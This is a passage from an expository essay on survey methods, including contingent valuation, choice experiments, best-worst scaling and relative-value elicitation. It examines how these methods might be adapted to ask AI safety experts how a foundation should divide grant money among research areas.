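After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to decide whether surveys could show how much such damage matters to people who never visit the coast. It appointed a panel that included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), the panel concluded that a good survey was reliable enough to give a court a starting point for assessing damages, but not to settle the amount. It also set out rules for running such a survey.

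An interviewer who follows the rules describes a programme, such as escort ships for tankers, and a one-off tax to pay for it. He reminds the respondent that there are unspoilt coasts elsewhere and other things she could buy, then asks whether she would vote for the programme if it cost her $60. Other respondents vote on different prices. The share of yes votes should fall as the price rises, and researchers use how quickly it falls to estimate what people would pay on average.

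Arrow and colleagues had two reasons for preferring a vote to an open question such as "What is the most you would pay?" People rarely have to price a coastline, so trivial details of the survey can change the sum they name. People who care about the coast can also name an enormous sum to make their point, since they won't have to pay it. In a vote at a fixed price of $60, people have no reason to misstate whether they think the programme is worth the money. Johnston and colleagues kept the vote but questioned the panel's preference for personal interviews, which predated internet surveys and which few researchers had adopted.

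A stated price can influence the answers too. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, describe an experiment in which museum visitors said how much they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. Visitors who had first considered a price of $5 named $20 on average, and those who had first considered $400 named $143. An AI safety expert who reads "$10 million" in one question may similarly stay near that figure when she names a suitable budget in the next.

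Surveys include the reminders because respondents may assume that nobody will ever ask them to pay for anything else. Arrow and colleagues doubted that the average household would pay even $5 to prevent each of the many kinds of environmental damage, since the total could exceed its income. They suggested stating what the alternatives cost, but weren't sure how many to list. People overspend on the programme being valued if the list is too short, and spread their money over things that nobody will provide if it is too long.

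The table adapts the question to a survey of experts.

| Part of the question | Oil-spill survey | Survey of AI safety experts |
|---|---|---|
| Described change | A programme that prevents spills for ten years | A two-year programme of dangerous-capability tests |
| Payment | A one-off tax on the respondent's household | $10 million from a named foundation |
| Alternatives | Unspoilt coasts and other uses of the household's money | Existing work on the problem and the grant the foundation would otherwise make |
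| Vote | For or against the programme at the stated tax | This grant or the other one |
| Way to decline | "No answer", followed by a question about why | "I don't know this field well enough" |

The payment is the part of a contingent valuation question that changes the most when the question is adapted for experts. An expert isn't spending her own money, so the question needs to name a specific alternative that she values and would have to give up.

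Another of the panel's rules should not carry over at all. When it is unclear which design is better, Arrow and colleagues want researchers to choose the one that gives the lower value. This is a sensible precaution in a lawsuit, where people tend to exaggerate and somebody has to pay. It would not help a foundation compare two research areas, because undervaluing one area is the same mistake as overvaluing the other.

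Voting also requires many respondents. The panel calculated that 1,000 respondents give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a single yes-or-no question, if they all vote on the same price. If researchers split 50 experts evenly among five sums, only ten vote on each, and a result of 50% has a standard error of 16 points. With so few experts, researchers would have to ask each one about several sums. They should then randomise which sum comes first, to measure how much it influences the later answers.

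### 2,000 birds or 200,000

People often name similar sums for small and large programmes. In the best-known experiment, Desvousges and colleagues (1992) told respondents that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. They think respondents pictured one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and chose a sum based on how the picture made them feel, which didn't depend on the number of birds.

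Defenders of the method blamed the survey's wording. It described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents may have thought of both as very few. This is a fair criticism of one experiment. Another defence is that each additional bird matters less than the last. Arrow and colleagues accepted that some decline in value was reasonable but found it hard to see why anyone would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and nothing for the next 198,000.

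Other surveys had similar trouble. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. In a drinking-water study by two of the method's defenders, people would pay only four times as much to remove a risk 600 times as large, or about 16% more for each doubling of the risk. Johnston and colleagues consider it largely established that contingent valuation can detect differences in scope. They and the critics can both be right, because a 16% rise is small but still passes a test of whether payments rise at all.

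To run this test on experts, researchers could ask one group what an extra $10 million would achieve in an area and another group what an extra $100 million would achieve. The groups need to be separate because an expert who sees both sums will notice that one is ten times the other and adjust her answer, even if she would have ignored the amount had she seen only one. Arrow and colleagues rejected surveys that show each person several sizes for much the same reason.

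A research area can run out of useful work to fund, which makes it different from the birds. Ruth thinks the next $10 million for dangerous-capability tests would avert 4 units of harm and pay for all the useful work left, so she should also answer 4 units for $100 million. For interpretability, she should answer 3 units for $10 million and 30 for $100 million. Daniel, who thinks returns are logarithmic, should say that $100 million would do 6.4 times as much good as $10 million in interpretability and 3.5 times as much in confidential computing, which has less funding now. Experts who give the same answer for both sums haven't necessarily ignored the amount, so the researchers have to ask them why, as the NOAA panel recommended doing after every vote. An expert has thought about the amount if they say "there are only about twenty people who could do this work," but probably hasn't if they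 say "this area is vital."

### Parts that cost more than the whole

Sums that look reasonable one at a time can add up to an absurd total. If experts named an average of $20 million for each of the 105 sub-areas in the O'Brien survey, they would be asking for $2.1 billion, about twice what Coefficient Giving is expected to give in 2026. The amount people name for an item also depends heavily on whether they value it alone or divide a larger sum. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people said they would pay $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when asked only about that. When people instead named a sum for environmental protection as a whole and then divided it up, they assigned 29 cents to the same protection.

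The economist Peter Diamond proposed an *adding-up test* for such inconsistencies. For a programme with two parts, the condition is:

value of both parts = value of part 1 + value of part 2 when part 1 is already in place and paid for

Researchers ask a separate group about each of the three values. The condition at the end of the formula is important because one part may partly replace another. Suppose Ruth thinks that cyber evaluations and research quantifying cyber threats would each prevent 4 units of harm on their own, but only 6 together because they would discover many of the same things. If researchers ask her about each one separately, her answers add up to 8, even though they are consistent. If they tell her that the evaluations already have funding, she should value the threat research at 2, which gives the correct total of 6.

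Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) applied the test to a four-part programme for cleaner rivers and lakes. Respondents' values added up to about $610 for the separate parts, compared with about $201 for the whole programme. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"*, reproduced these figures but disputed what they meant. He argued that the survey hadn't properly told respondents that earlier parts were already in place and paid for, so the separate values should add up to more than the whole, as in Ruth's example.

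Whitehead also thought the data were poor. The survey used a small online sample of volunteers, and support for the whole programme rose from 61% at $45 to 69% at $80, though a higher price should have reduced it. When he estimated the values in three other ways, the gap between the parts and the whole was statistically significant in only one.

Whitehead's objection to the question is stronger than his new estimates. In one of the two analyses that passed the test, the parts still added up to $168 more than the whole. The data were so noisy that a gap of this size could have been chance, but that is weak evidence that the gap was zero. This analysis also allowed people to place a negative value on cleaner water. When Whitehead ruled out negative values, the gap grew to $680 and the analysis failed the test. Desvousges, Mathews and Train later published a reply listing 12 mistakes, and Whitehead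 has conceded one, about how he compared confidence intervals. Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, accept the theory behind the test but say it raises practical issues.

An AI safety survey could ask one group of experts about $20 million for a whole category, a second group about $10 million for its first half, and a third about $10 million for the other half, assuming the first half is already funded. If the answers for the two halves added up to three times the answer for the whole, a funder shouldn't add up answers for narrow areas to decide what a category deserves. A panel of 50 could detect a gap that large only if its members roughly agreed with one another. The water survey had more than 150 people in a group, and its results were still open to dispute.

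### When nothing depends on the answer

An early sceptic of these surveys wrote, "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." Researchers have tested this by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. In one experiment that Arrow and colleagues describe, one group said whether they would donate to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and another group had the chance to donate immediately. More people were willing to give when the donation was hypothetical. Those who agreed to give named similar amounts in both groups, so the exaggeration was mainly in the number of donors. In a study of strawberries, people overstated how much they would buy by as much as 50%.

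The method's defenders reply that a survey about an imaginary donation gives people little reason to answer carefully. It may even give them a reason to exaggerate, since saying yes could encourage a charity to launch an appeal without obliging them to contribute. Economists including Carson and Groves (2007) have studied how a question can give people an incentive to tell the truth. One requirement is that the question be *consequential*, which Johnston and colleagues define as the respondent believing that her answer might influence the decision and that she will have to pay if the programme goes ahead. They add that this doesn't guarantee honest answers, because the form of the question matters too.

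An expert survey can meet only half of this definition, because the answers can affect how money is spent but the experts won't have to pay. A foundation can tell experts that its board will use their answers to allocate $30 million in March, which should make them take more care than a vague promise to "inform the field" would. But it also gives those who might receive the money more reason to exaggerate.

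Naming the alternative use of the money can also change what experts recommend. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of stated willingness to pay for public goods*, paired seven public health problems with seven environmental ones. Some people said what they would pay towards each problem in a list. Among those who gave different amounts to the two problems in a pair, 41% gave more to the health problem. Other people read that the budget could cover only one of the two, and 66% of their choices were for health. Kahneman and colleagues explain that a threat to coral reefs seems serious beside other environmental problems, and people compare it with human illness only when something prompts them to. Experts may likewise judge an interpretability grant against other interpretability grants unless the survey mentions what else the foundation could fund.

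### Do dollar answers only express attitudes?

Kahneman and colleagues go further and conclude from these problems that people have an attitude toward a species or a clean lake, a weak or strong feeling for or against it, rather than a stable price in mind. People express this attitude in whatever units the survey provides. If so, a rating scale would measure the same thing with less noise.

Their main evidence comes from the study by Kahneman and Ritov, in which 1,441 museum visitors judged 37 public issues. Each person gave only one kind of answer. The average answers ranked the issues similarly whichever kind people gave, with a correlation of 0.76 between payments and ratings of importance, and 0.84 between payments and political support. The table shows how much of the variation in individual answers came from differences between the issues. The rest came from differences between people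 and from noise.

| Type of answer | Original answers | Answers converted to each person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the problem | 16% | 28% |
| Satisfaction from contributing | 12% | 26% |
| Political support | 8% | 26% |
| Willingness to pay | 4% | 23% |

The payments are by far the noisiest in their original form, partly because some people name large sums for everything and others small ones, much as one person might call every noise a 70 and another a 7. Using logarithms of the payments doubles their figure from 4% to 8%, the same as for political support. Converting every answer to a ranking nearly eliminates the difference between the payments and the ratings. So the payments contained almost as much information about the order of the issues as the ratings did, but a simple average lost much of it.

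The similar orders don't prove that the payments were only attitudes, because people with a true price for each issue would presumably also rate the expensive ones as more important. Insensitivity to scope is better evidence for the theory, but ratings show it too. Kahneman and colleagues describe how people responded to declines in the populations of various animals. In both ratings of importance and contributions in dollars, the size of the decline added about the same amount whether the species was popular or not, although the size should matter more for an animal people care about more. A funder who switched from dollars to ratings would get less noisy answers, but they could still take too little account of numbers.

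Defenders of contingent valuation also point out that surveys of how people will vote have often predicted real referendums fairly well. Kahneman and colleagues reply that this shows only that a survey can predict a vote with the same wording and context. That limitation is serious for a court that wants to know what a lake is worth, but less so for a foundation that asks its advisers about the exact decision its board will face.

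The strongest reason to keep asking experts about dollars comes from another experiment by the critics. People acting as jurors judged companies whose products had injured someone. The size of the company did not affect how outrageous they found its behaviour or how severely they wanted to punish it, but it strongly affected the damages they awarded, since a payment that ruins a small firm may do little harm to a large one. The dollar answers therefore contained relevant information that the ratings lacked. An expert may likewise rate two areas as equally important but know that one needs a secure laboratory and the other needs two researchers and a laptop.

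The NOAA panel and its critics proposed the same way to make sums of money easier to judge. Experts and officials would first agree on dollar values for a few standard cases, and respondents would then compare each new case with these rather than price it from scratch. Arrow and colleagues suggested asking whether people would pay much more, more, about the same, less or much less to prevent a new spill than to prevent "Standard Spill A". They noted that market researchers estimate relative demand for products better than absolute demand. A survey of AI safety experts could describe what two or three completed programmes cost and achieved, then ask whether the next $10 million for monitoring AI agents would do more or less good than each. An expert could answer "more" for every area, and funders would know what she was comparing it with.

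### The price of an alignment researcher

The blogger Scott Alexander tried something similar in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024). He asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to value goods such as a new AI journalist, a think tank or an improvement in US policy. He got 61 responses and kept 50, removing the rest mostly because the respondents failed a comprehension check.

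A dollar means different things to people who manage different amounts of money, so Alexander used another unit, one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. One of the goods measured in this unit was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied that one researcher was worth $125,000, which Alexander rounded to $100,000 to convert the other values to dollars. He warned the estimates varied widely and recommended the results only as a very rough starting point.

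One reader pointed out that $100,000 was four to five times what it cost to add a person to a MATS cohort. Another reader explained why this gap wasn't enough reason to give MATS more money. Alexander's survey had measured the average value of a graduate, but a funder needed the marginal value of a place, which would go to the next person on the list, who might be worse. Most graduates had also spent a long time learning about the field beforehand, partly at other organisations' expense.

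Some of the other goods were even harder to value. The medians implied that improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points was worth about $8.1 million to a grantmaker, or 13 technical AI academics. One commenter thought this absurdly low for a government that can make binding rules for every leading AI company. Another replied that influential think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. They may have been picturing different things, since Alexander had defined the improvement as moving the middle of the range of possible policies from the 50th percentile to the 55th, according to the respondent's own idea of a good outcome. Someone who expects all the likely policies to be about equally bad should consider this nearly worthless, and one commenter said he would probably rather have the equivalent 32.5 video explainers.

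Readers also asked whether an "academic" included doctoral students, and whether they should value one year of a person's work or a whole career. If some respondents imagined one year and others imagined twenty, their answers could differ by a factor of twenty even if they agreed about everything else. An oil-spill survey that didn't specify whether a tax was annual would have the same problem.

Combining the medians also produced odd results. One reader calculated that improving US policy by 5 points would take 93 typical policy staff, but perhaps no respondent believed this. Suppose three experts value a policy worker at 1, 2 and 10 researchers, and the policy improvement at 100, 10 and 50 researchers. The medians are 2 and 50, which suggests that the improvement is worth 25 workers. But the first expert thinks it is worth 100 workers, and the other two think it is worth 5. To learn how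 experts compare two goods, survey designers should calculate each expert's ratio before taking the median.

A reader who analysed the data found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and the same was true of outreach and technical research. This suggests that respondents had real opinions and weren't answering at random, although it doesn't show whether those opinions were right. Alexander could have improved the unit by naming a particular past MATS cohort, with its budget and what its graduates went on to do. He could also have asked half the respondents about $1 million for the grantmaker and the other half about $10 million, to see whether they valued the larger sum at many more researchers or only a few more.

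## What do choice experiments and best-worst tasks add?

Alexander's respondents had to say how many alignment researchers a better AI policy was worth, which is hard to estimate. An expert who can't put a number on a grant's value may still know which of two grants she would rather fund. In a discrete choice experiment she only has to choose, and researchers infer the numbers from many such choices.

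### Describing grants by their features

Researchers start by picking a few *attributes*, the features on which the options differ, and a few levels for each. For AI safety grants, the attributes might be the harm that success would avert (10, 20 or 30 units), the chance of success (25%, 50% or 75%), the time until results (two, four or six years) and the cost ($10 million, $20 million or $30 million). These levels combine into 81 possible grants, which is too many for experts to compare, so researchers select combinations in which the attributes vary separately. If the expensive grants always had the best chance of success, researchers couldn't tell whether experts were responding to the cost or to the chance of success.

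Each expert might answer 12 questions like this one, without seeing the last column.

| Option | Harm averted if it succeeds | Chance of success | Time | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 30 units | 75% | 4 years | $20 million | 1.0 |
| Grant B | 20 units | 50% | 2 years | $20 million | 0.5 |
| Grant C | 10 units | 75% | 2 years | $30 million | 0 |
| None of these | | | | | 0 |

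*Utility* is a score for how attractive an option is. The scores here come from made-up weights, with the chance in percentage points and the cost in millions of dollars:

V = 0.05 × harm + 0.02 × chance − 0.25 × years − 0.05 × cost

For grant A, this gives 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 − 1 = 1.0. In a real study, the weights are the unknowns, and researchers call them coefficients.

People don't always choose the option with the highest score, because they have reasons that the attributes leave out and because they are sometimes inconsistent. The *logit model* therefore adds a random amount to each option's utility. With a particular assumption about how these amounts vary, the probability that someone chooses option i is:

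P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ)

The sum runs over all the options. In the example, the four exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 1, which add up to 6.37. The model therefore predicts that about 43% of experts will choose grant A, 26% grant B, 16% grant C and 16% none of them.

A computer estimates the coefficients by searching for the values that make the experts' actual choices most probable. With only two options, the calculation is simple. If 73% of experts choose one grant and 27% the other, the difference in utility is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

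The model estimates how much more experts value one option than another from how often they choose each. If all 50 experts on a panel slightly preferred grant A to grant B for the same reason, the estimated difference would be enormous. Varying the cost helps, because a slight preference for grant A should disappear once that grant costs a few million dollars more.

The formula can also overstate support for near-duplicates. Suppose the list also included a copy of grant A under a different name. The formula gives each copy 30%, so together they would attract 60% of the choices, up from 43% for grant A alone. Experts who noticed the grants were the same would presumably split the original 43% between them. More flexible models can reduce this error, but a survey designer should still avoid offering two versions of the same work in one question.

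### A price for each feature

Dividing one coefficient by another shows how much of one feature people would give up for another. In the example, an extra 10 percentage points of success adds 0.2 to a grant's utility, and each extra $1 million of cost takes away 0.05. Experts with these weights would therefore pay 0.2/0.05 = $4 million for the better chance. They would pay $5 million to get results a year sooner. If people chose more erratically, all the coefficients would shrink in proportion, but the ratios would stay the same.

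Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, used this method with 781 Dutch people who had type 2 diabetes. Participants chose between lifestyle programmes that differed in their meal plans, exercise schedules, consultations, expected weight loss and yearly cost. When they had to choose a programme, the coefficient was 0.75 for losing 10 kilograms and −0.97 for each €100 of yearly cost, so they valued the weight loss at about €77 a year.

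These patients expected to pay for the programme themselves, whereas an AI safety expert's choices would show what she thinks a foundation should pay.

Adding up a project's attributes is a poor way to measure its value. A project with no chance of success averts no harm, but its score still rises with the size of the problem. If an expert cares about the average harm averted, raising the chance of success from 25% to 50% should be worth three times as much for a problem of 30 units as for one of 10, yet an additive formula values both increases equally. Researchers can add a term for harm multiplied by chance, but they need more answers to estimate its coefficient.

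The most serious limitation is that researchers tell experts each grant's chance of success, which funders usually want to learn from the experts. Choices among described grants show how experts weigh speed against cost, for example, but not whether they think interpretability has a 25% or a 75% chance of producing anything useful. Researchers can instead name the area and let experts rely on their own beliefs about its prospects, but must then estimate a separate value for every area.

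### What "none of these" reveals

Without the last option in the example, experts would choose grants A, B and C about 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. These percentages would be the same if every grant's utility were 1 higher or 2 lower, because they depend only on the differences in utility between the grants. A survey that forces people to choose a grant therefore measures only relative value.

Adding an *opt-out*, an answer that selects none of the options on offer, lets experts compare the grants with something outside the list. If every grant's utility were 1 higher, the share choosing "none of these" would fall from 16% to 6%, and if every grant's utility were 2 lower, it would rise to 58%. The answers therefore show whether experts think the grants are worth funding at all, provided the survey says what happens to the money otherwise. "None" might mean that the foundation saves it for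 next year or spends it on malaria nets, and an expert could reasonably answer differently in the two cases.

People can also opt out to avoid a difficult choice, as some participants probably did in a study by Veldwijk and colleagues. Each participant answered nine questions about lifestyle programmes with an opt-out and nine without, and 22% opted out all nine times. People with less education opted out more often, as did those who got the opt-out in the first half of the questionnaire instead of the second. Other participants, though, simply didn't want a lifestyle programme.

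Offering the opt-out did not change how the attributes ranked in importance, but it changed how much people would pay for some of them. People would pay €44 a year for a general exercise schedule instead of a flexible one when they had to choose a programme, but only €19 when they could decline. A funder who used such an experiment to set the size of a grant could get a very different figure depending on whether the question had an opt-out.

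Veldwijk and colleagues suggest a *dual response*, in which people first choose among the options and then say whether they would rather have none. Even someone who would decline every option still reveals which one she dislikes least. Hung, Liu and colleagues found in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* that people considered their budget when answering the second question but not the first.

The format also works when respondents aren't spending their own money. In *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, people in health care chose which of two assessments to recommend to their organisation, then said whether they would recommend it over having no assessment. A foundation could ask its advisers to choose between two grants, then say whether they would fund the chosen one or keep the money for a named alternative.

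### Picking the best and the worst

In *best-worst scaling*, which market researchers call MaxDiff, the respondent sees several small sets of items and picks the best and the worst in each. *The rise of best-worst scaling for prioritization* (2024) counted 526 publications before 2023 that used it to set priorities, about two-thirds of them in health and agriculture.

Suppose Ruth compares four areas by what the next $10 million would achieve in each. She puts incident reporting first, then dangerous-capability tests, monitoring AI agents and interpretability. Each question shows her three of the four areas. There are four possible sets of three, so she answers four questions and sees each area three times.

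| Area | Times best | Times worst | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Ruth's scores add up to zero, as anyone's would, because every set produces exactly one "best" and one "worst". The scores are therefore ipsative, like the shares in a budget split. A colleague who thought all four areas were a waste of money, but ranked them in the same order, would get the same scores. Ruth would also have to call one area the worst in a set of three that she thought were all excellent.

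*Implementing clinical guidelines for gestational weight gain care* used best-worst scaling to rank obstacles to better care in pregnancy, partly because it stops people from calling every obstacle important. It would also make AI safety experts who rate 40 areas at 4 or above choose among them.

Ruth's scores are also evenly spaced, although she thinks the next $10 million would avert 9 units of harm in incident reporting and only 4 in dangerous-capability tests. Anyone who answered these four questions consistently would get +3, +1, −1 and −3. Unequal gaps appear only when researchers combine many people's answers, and they mostly show how often people disagree about the order. A funder who divided money in proportion to such scores would be assuming that the more people agree that one area is better than another, the larger the difference between them.

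### Stars for autism research

*Feasibility of a best–worst scaling exercise to set priorities for autism research* (Davis, Howard and colleagues, 2022) compared best-worst scaling with something very like a budget split. Most of the 219 participants were parents or other relatives of people with autism, and the rest included autistic adults, service providers and researchers. In each of 18 questions, participants picked the most and least appealing of five features of an imaginary research project, such as "the treatment develops life skills" or a cost of at least $5 million. Davis and colleagues used the answers to give each feature a weight, then added up the weights to calculate the value of 17 real research areas.

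The same people also divided 12 stars among the 17 areas, with at most four stars per area, and six stars among the nine attributes behind the features.

| | Best-worst task | Dividing stars |
|---|---|---|
| Items skipped | 10% | 26% |
| First research priority | Which traits of children, families and treatments lead to the best and worst outcomes | The same |
| Second | How changes in one part of a child's life affect others | Combining several treatments |
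| Third | Dietary treatments | Behavioural treatments |

The two methods ranked the nine attributes fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.70. For the 17 research areas, the correlation was only 0.24, which could easily be due to chance. Davis and colleagues conclude that the methods gave similar results and recommend best-worst scaling because people found it easier. The conclusion that the results were similar is reasonable for the attributes but doesn't fit the research areas.

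The two methods also differed in more than format. People put their stars directly on behavioural treatments, but the best-worst value of those treatments was calculated from nine general attributes. A parent whose child had benefited from one of the treatments could show it with her stars, but the calculation could not include that experience. A foundation that scored AI safety grants by their features could similarly miss its advisers' specific knowledge. It should ask them directly about a few of the grants and check whether their answers match the calculated scores.

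The weights also depend on the levels researchers choose. The share of autistic children who would benefit affected people's choices more than twice as much as the cost of the research. But the survey described the cost only as below $5 million or at least $5 million. If people had compared $1 million with $100 million, cost might have mattered more.

Even though participants found the best-worst questions easier, they disliked being forced to choose.

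### Asking whether all, some or none deserve money

Jordan Louviere, who invented best-worst scaling, suggested asking after each set of four whether all, some or none of the items are important. Orme (2009) tested the idea for the survey software company Sawtooth Software in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*. An AI safety survey could ask whether all, some or none of the four areas deserve the next $10 million more than a named alternative does. Ruth might answer "all" every time, while the colleague who thinks the areas are a waste of money would answer "none".

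The analysis treats the threshold for being important as an extra item with a utility of 0, much like the opt-out in a choice experiment. If a respondent says "all", every item in the set ranks above the threshold, and if she says "none", every item ranks below it. Market researchers call this *anchoring* because it fixes the scores to a point outside the list. It is unrelated to the bias of the same name, in which a stated price influences people's answers.

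Orme tested it on 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs. He used a first survey to identify the 12 best and the 12 worst, then showed each new group of 54 to 60 people only one of these halves. Ordinary best-worst scores couldn't have shown which half was better, because they add up to zero in each group. With the extra question, all 12 of the better features scored above all 12 of the worse ones. People who saw the better half said "all four are important" 44% of the time, compared with 16% for those who saw the worse half. The question added only about three seconds per set.

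Orme cautions that anchored scores still aren't absolute, because people have different thresholds for calling something important. The extra question therefore brings back the problem of generous and strict raters, which best-worst scaling had avoided. Naming the alternative use of the money should help, since everyone then compares the areas with the same thing, but experts may still disagree about how good that alternative is.

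The extra question may also be the one people answer least realistically. In *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity* (Schramm and Lichters, 2024), 448 people in Germany judged 16 PlayStation games, each with a price. About half had a chance of receiving a game they chose in the survey, with its price deducted from their prize money. For the others, these answers were hypothetical. Everyone then made further choices that had real consequences and included the option to buy nothing.

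The survey predicted 64% to 66% of these choices when its own questions had consequences, but only 46% to 50% when they were hypothetical. The hypothetical surveys also overestimated how many people would buy a game, but they predicted how people ranked six games nearly as well as the surveys with consequences did. This suggests that hypothetical answers are more trustworthy about which option people prefer than about whether they want any of them. Schramm and Lichters also tried asking about each game separately at the end instead of after every set, which made no significant difference. The separate questions would suit an AI safety survey because they show which areas an expert considers worth funding.

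### Twenty categories and fifty experts

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues had 20 categories. If an expert sees them in sets of four, and each category appears four times, she needs 20 × 4 / 4 = 20 sets. Orme's respondents took about 26 seconds for each set and its extra question. At that speed, 20 sets would take less than nine minutes, but experts would need longer because topics such as secure hardware take more thought than a drive-through menu. The same design for all 105 sub-areas needs 105 sets, which would take about 45 minutes at the same speed, and most of the sub-areas would be outside the expert's field.

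Researchers could ask each expert only about the areas she knows and use the anchor to put everyone's answers on one scale. This worked in Orme's experiment because he recruited both groups the same way. Experts in different fields may have different thresholds, so evaluations could outscore learning theory just because evaluation researchers answer "all" more readily.

A rule of thumb by Johnson and Orme gives the smallest reasonable sample for a choice experiment:

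N > 500c / (t × a)

Here c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t is the number of questions per person and a is the number of options in each question. For the AI safety example, with three levels, 12 questions and three grants, the minimum is 42 experts. *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* used the rule for a survey of women in India and Nigeria, and notes that Orme advises at least doubling the result, which here would mean at least 84 experts.

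Other guidance on sample size varies. *What influences emergency general surgeons' treatment preferences for patients requiring nutritional support?*, a study of a similarly small group of specialists, says that a little over 100 people are typically enough and smaller samples are possible. *What Tinnitus Therapy Outcome Measures Are Important for Patients?* cites experience that researchers rarely need more than 20 people per version of a questionnaire. A panel of 50 is therefore probably large enough to estimate the average weights of four simple attributes, but only roughly.

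Fifty experts are far too few to estimate a value for each of 20 named categories in a choice experiment. Treating the category as an attribute with 20 levels raises the minimum sample under the same rule from 42 to 278. Fifty is also too few for most comparisons between groups, such as academics and company employees. *Medical Brain Drain*, a study of medical students' job choices, notes that no single accepted formula gives the sample size needed for such comparisons. Researchers would have to simulate the survey first to see which differences it could detect.

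The precision of the estimated opt-out rate depends on how often the same expert changes her answer. Fifty experts answering 12 questions each give 600 answers. If these were independent and half of them were "none of these", the margin of error would be 4 percentage points. If each expert either always or never opted out, the 600 answers would be only as informative as 50, and the margin would be 14 points. Almost half of Veldwijk and colleagues' participants always or never opted out.

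Best-worst scaling makes better use of a small panel. With 20 sets per expert, each category appears 200 times. Its average score can range from −1, if everyone always calls it the worst, to +1, if everyone always calls it the best. The standard error would be largest for a category that divides the experts evenly between "best" and "worst", at about 0.07 if all 200 answers were independent and 0.14 if each expert always gave the same answer. If the 20 averages were spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, neighbouring categories would be about 0.05 apart. The panel could tell the top five from the bottom five, but not reliably ninth place from tenth.

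### Six researchers and nine grants

Another way to compare grants is to ask how many times as valuable one is as another. Each answer contains far more information than a choice does, so even a handful of people can produce a complete scale. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (Sempere, 2021) describes a tool for collecting these ratios. If a user says A is three times as valuable as B and B is twice as valuable as C, A should be six times as valuable as C, but the user may give a different number when comparing A with C directly.

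Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tried the tool on six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They compared 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers largely agreed about the order but disagreed about how much more valuable one work was than another. For one researcher, the best work was about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, and for another, about 4 trillion times. One researcher's answers, multiplied together, implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put it at 33 times when he compared the two directly.

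Later that year, Sempere studied real grants. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) reports how six researchers judged nine grants from the foundation, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The grants included $100,000 for security research at Stanford and $1.145 million for AI safety research at Berkeley. Four years after the grants were made, the researchers estimated how much difference each had made and gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer.

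Five of them made these estimates in two ways. They used the tool to compare pairs of grants, and they filled in a tree by comparing each grant with a typical one of its kind, then comparing the typical grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 19 of 45 cases, the same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. One researcher's ranges failed to overlap for six of the nine grants, and another's for only one.

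After comparing their two sets of answers, the researchers gave a best guess. One assigned 71% of the total value to a single grant, for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, and 21% to the next. About a month later, most of the group discussed the grants for an hour, then divided roughly 100 units of value among them. Some participants found this easier and less painful than comparing pairs.

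Their final ranges mostly overlapped, which Sempere treats as a weak sign of accuracy. The sign is very weak for the Oxford grant, because one researcher's range of 0.1 to 1,000 would have overlapped with almost anyone's. Another's range, −16 to 54, included the possibility that the grant had done harm. The researchers may have converged because they learned from one another or deferred to confident colleagues. The experiment also can't show that dividing 100 units works better than comparing pairs, because the researchers did the division last, after they had all heard the arguments.

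The units measured value rather than money, so they don't directly show how to divide a budget. An expert who gave the Berkeley grant twice as many units as the Stanford one would be implying that it did less good per dollar, because it cost more than eleven times as much.

The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant. Sempere concluded that it could be useful for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but that important decisions need an explicit model of how a grant leads to results. He sketched one for the Oxford group, assuming a 12% chance that someone would build human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He also assumed that the group's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He calculated that the group reduced the risk of existential catastrophe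 by 0.081 percentage points, but his inputs give 0.16. He had mistakenly multiplied by the original 50% as well. Readers can find and correct a mistake like this in an explicit model, but they can't check how an expert arrived at 71 units out of 100.

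## Can experts forecast what each sum would achieve?

A survey can make its reasoning as easy to check as Sempere's model of the Oxford grant by dividing the work between the expert and the funder. For each area, the expert forecasts what $5 million, $10 million and $15 million would achieve. These forecasts form the area's *response curve*. The funder sets the budget and decides how much the results are worth, and a computer calculates how to divide the money. The expert doesn't have to say how much an area deserves, and she can raise her forecast for one area without lowering another.

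### When the first $5 million achieves almost nothing

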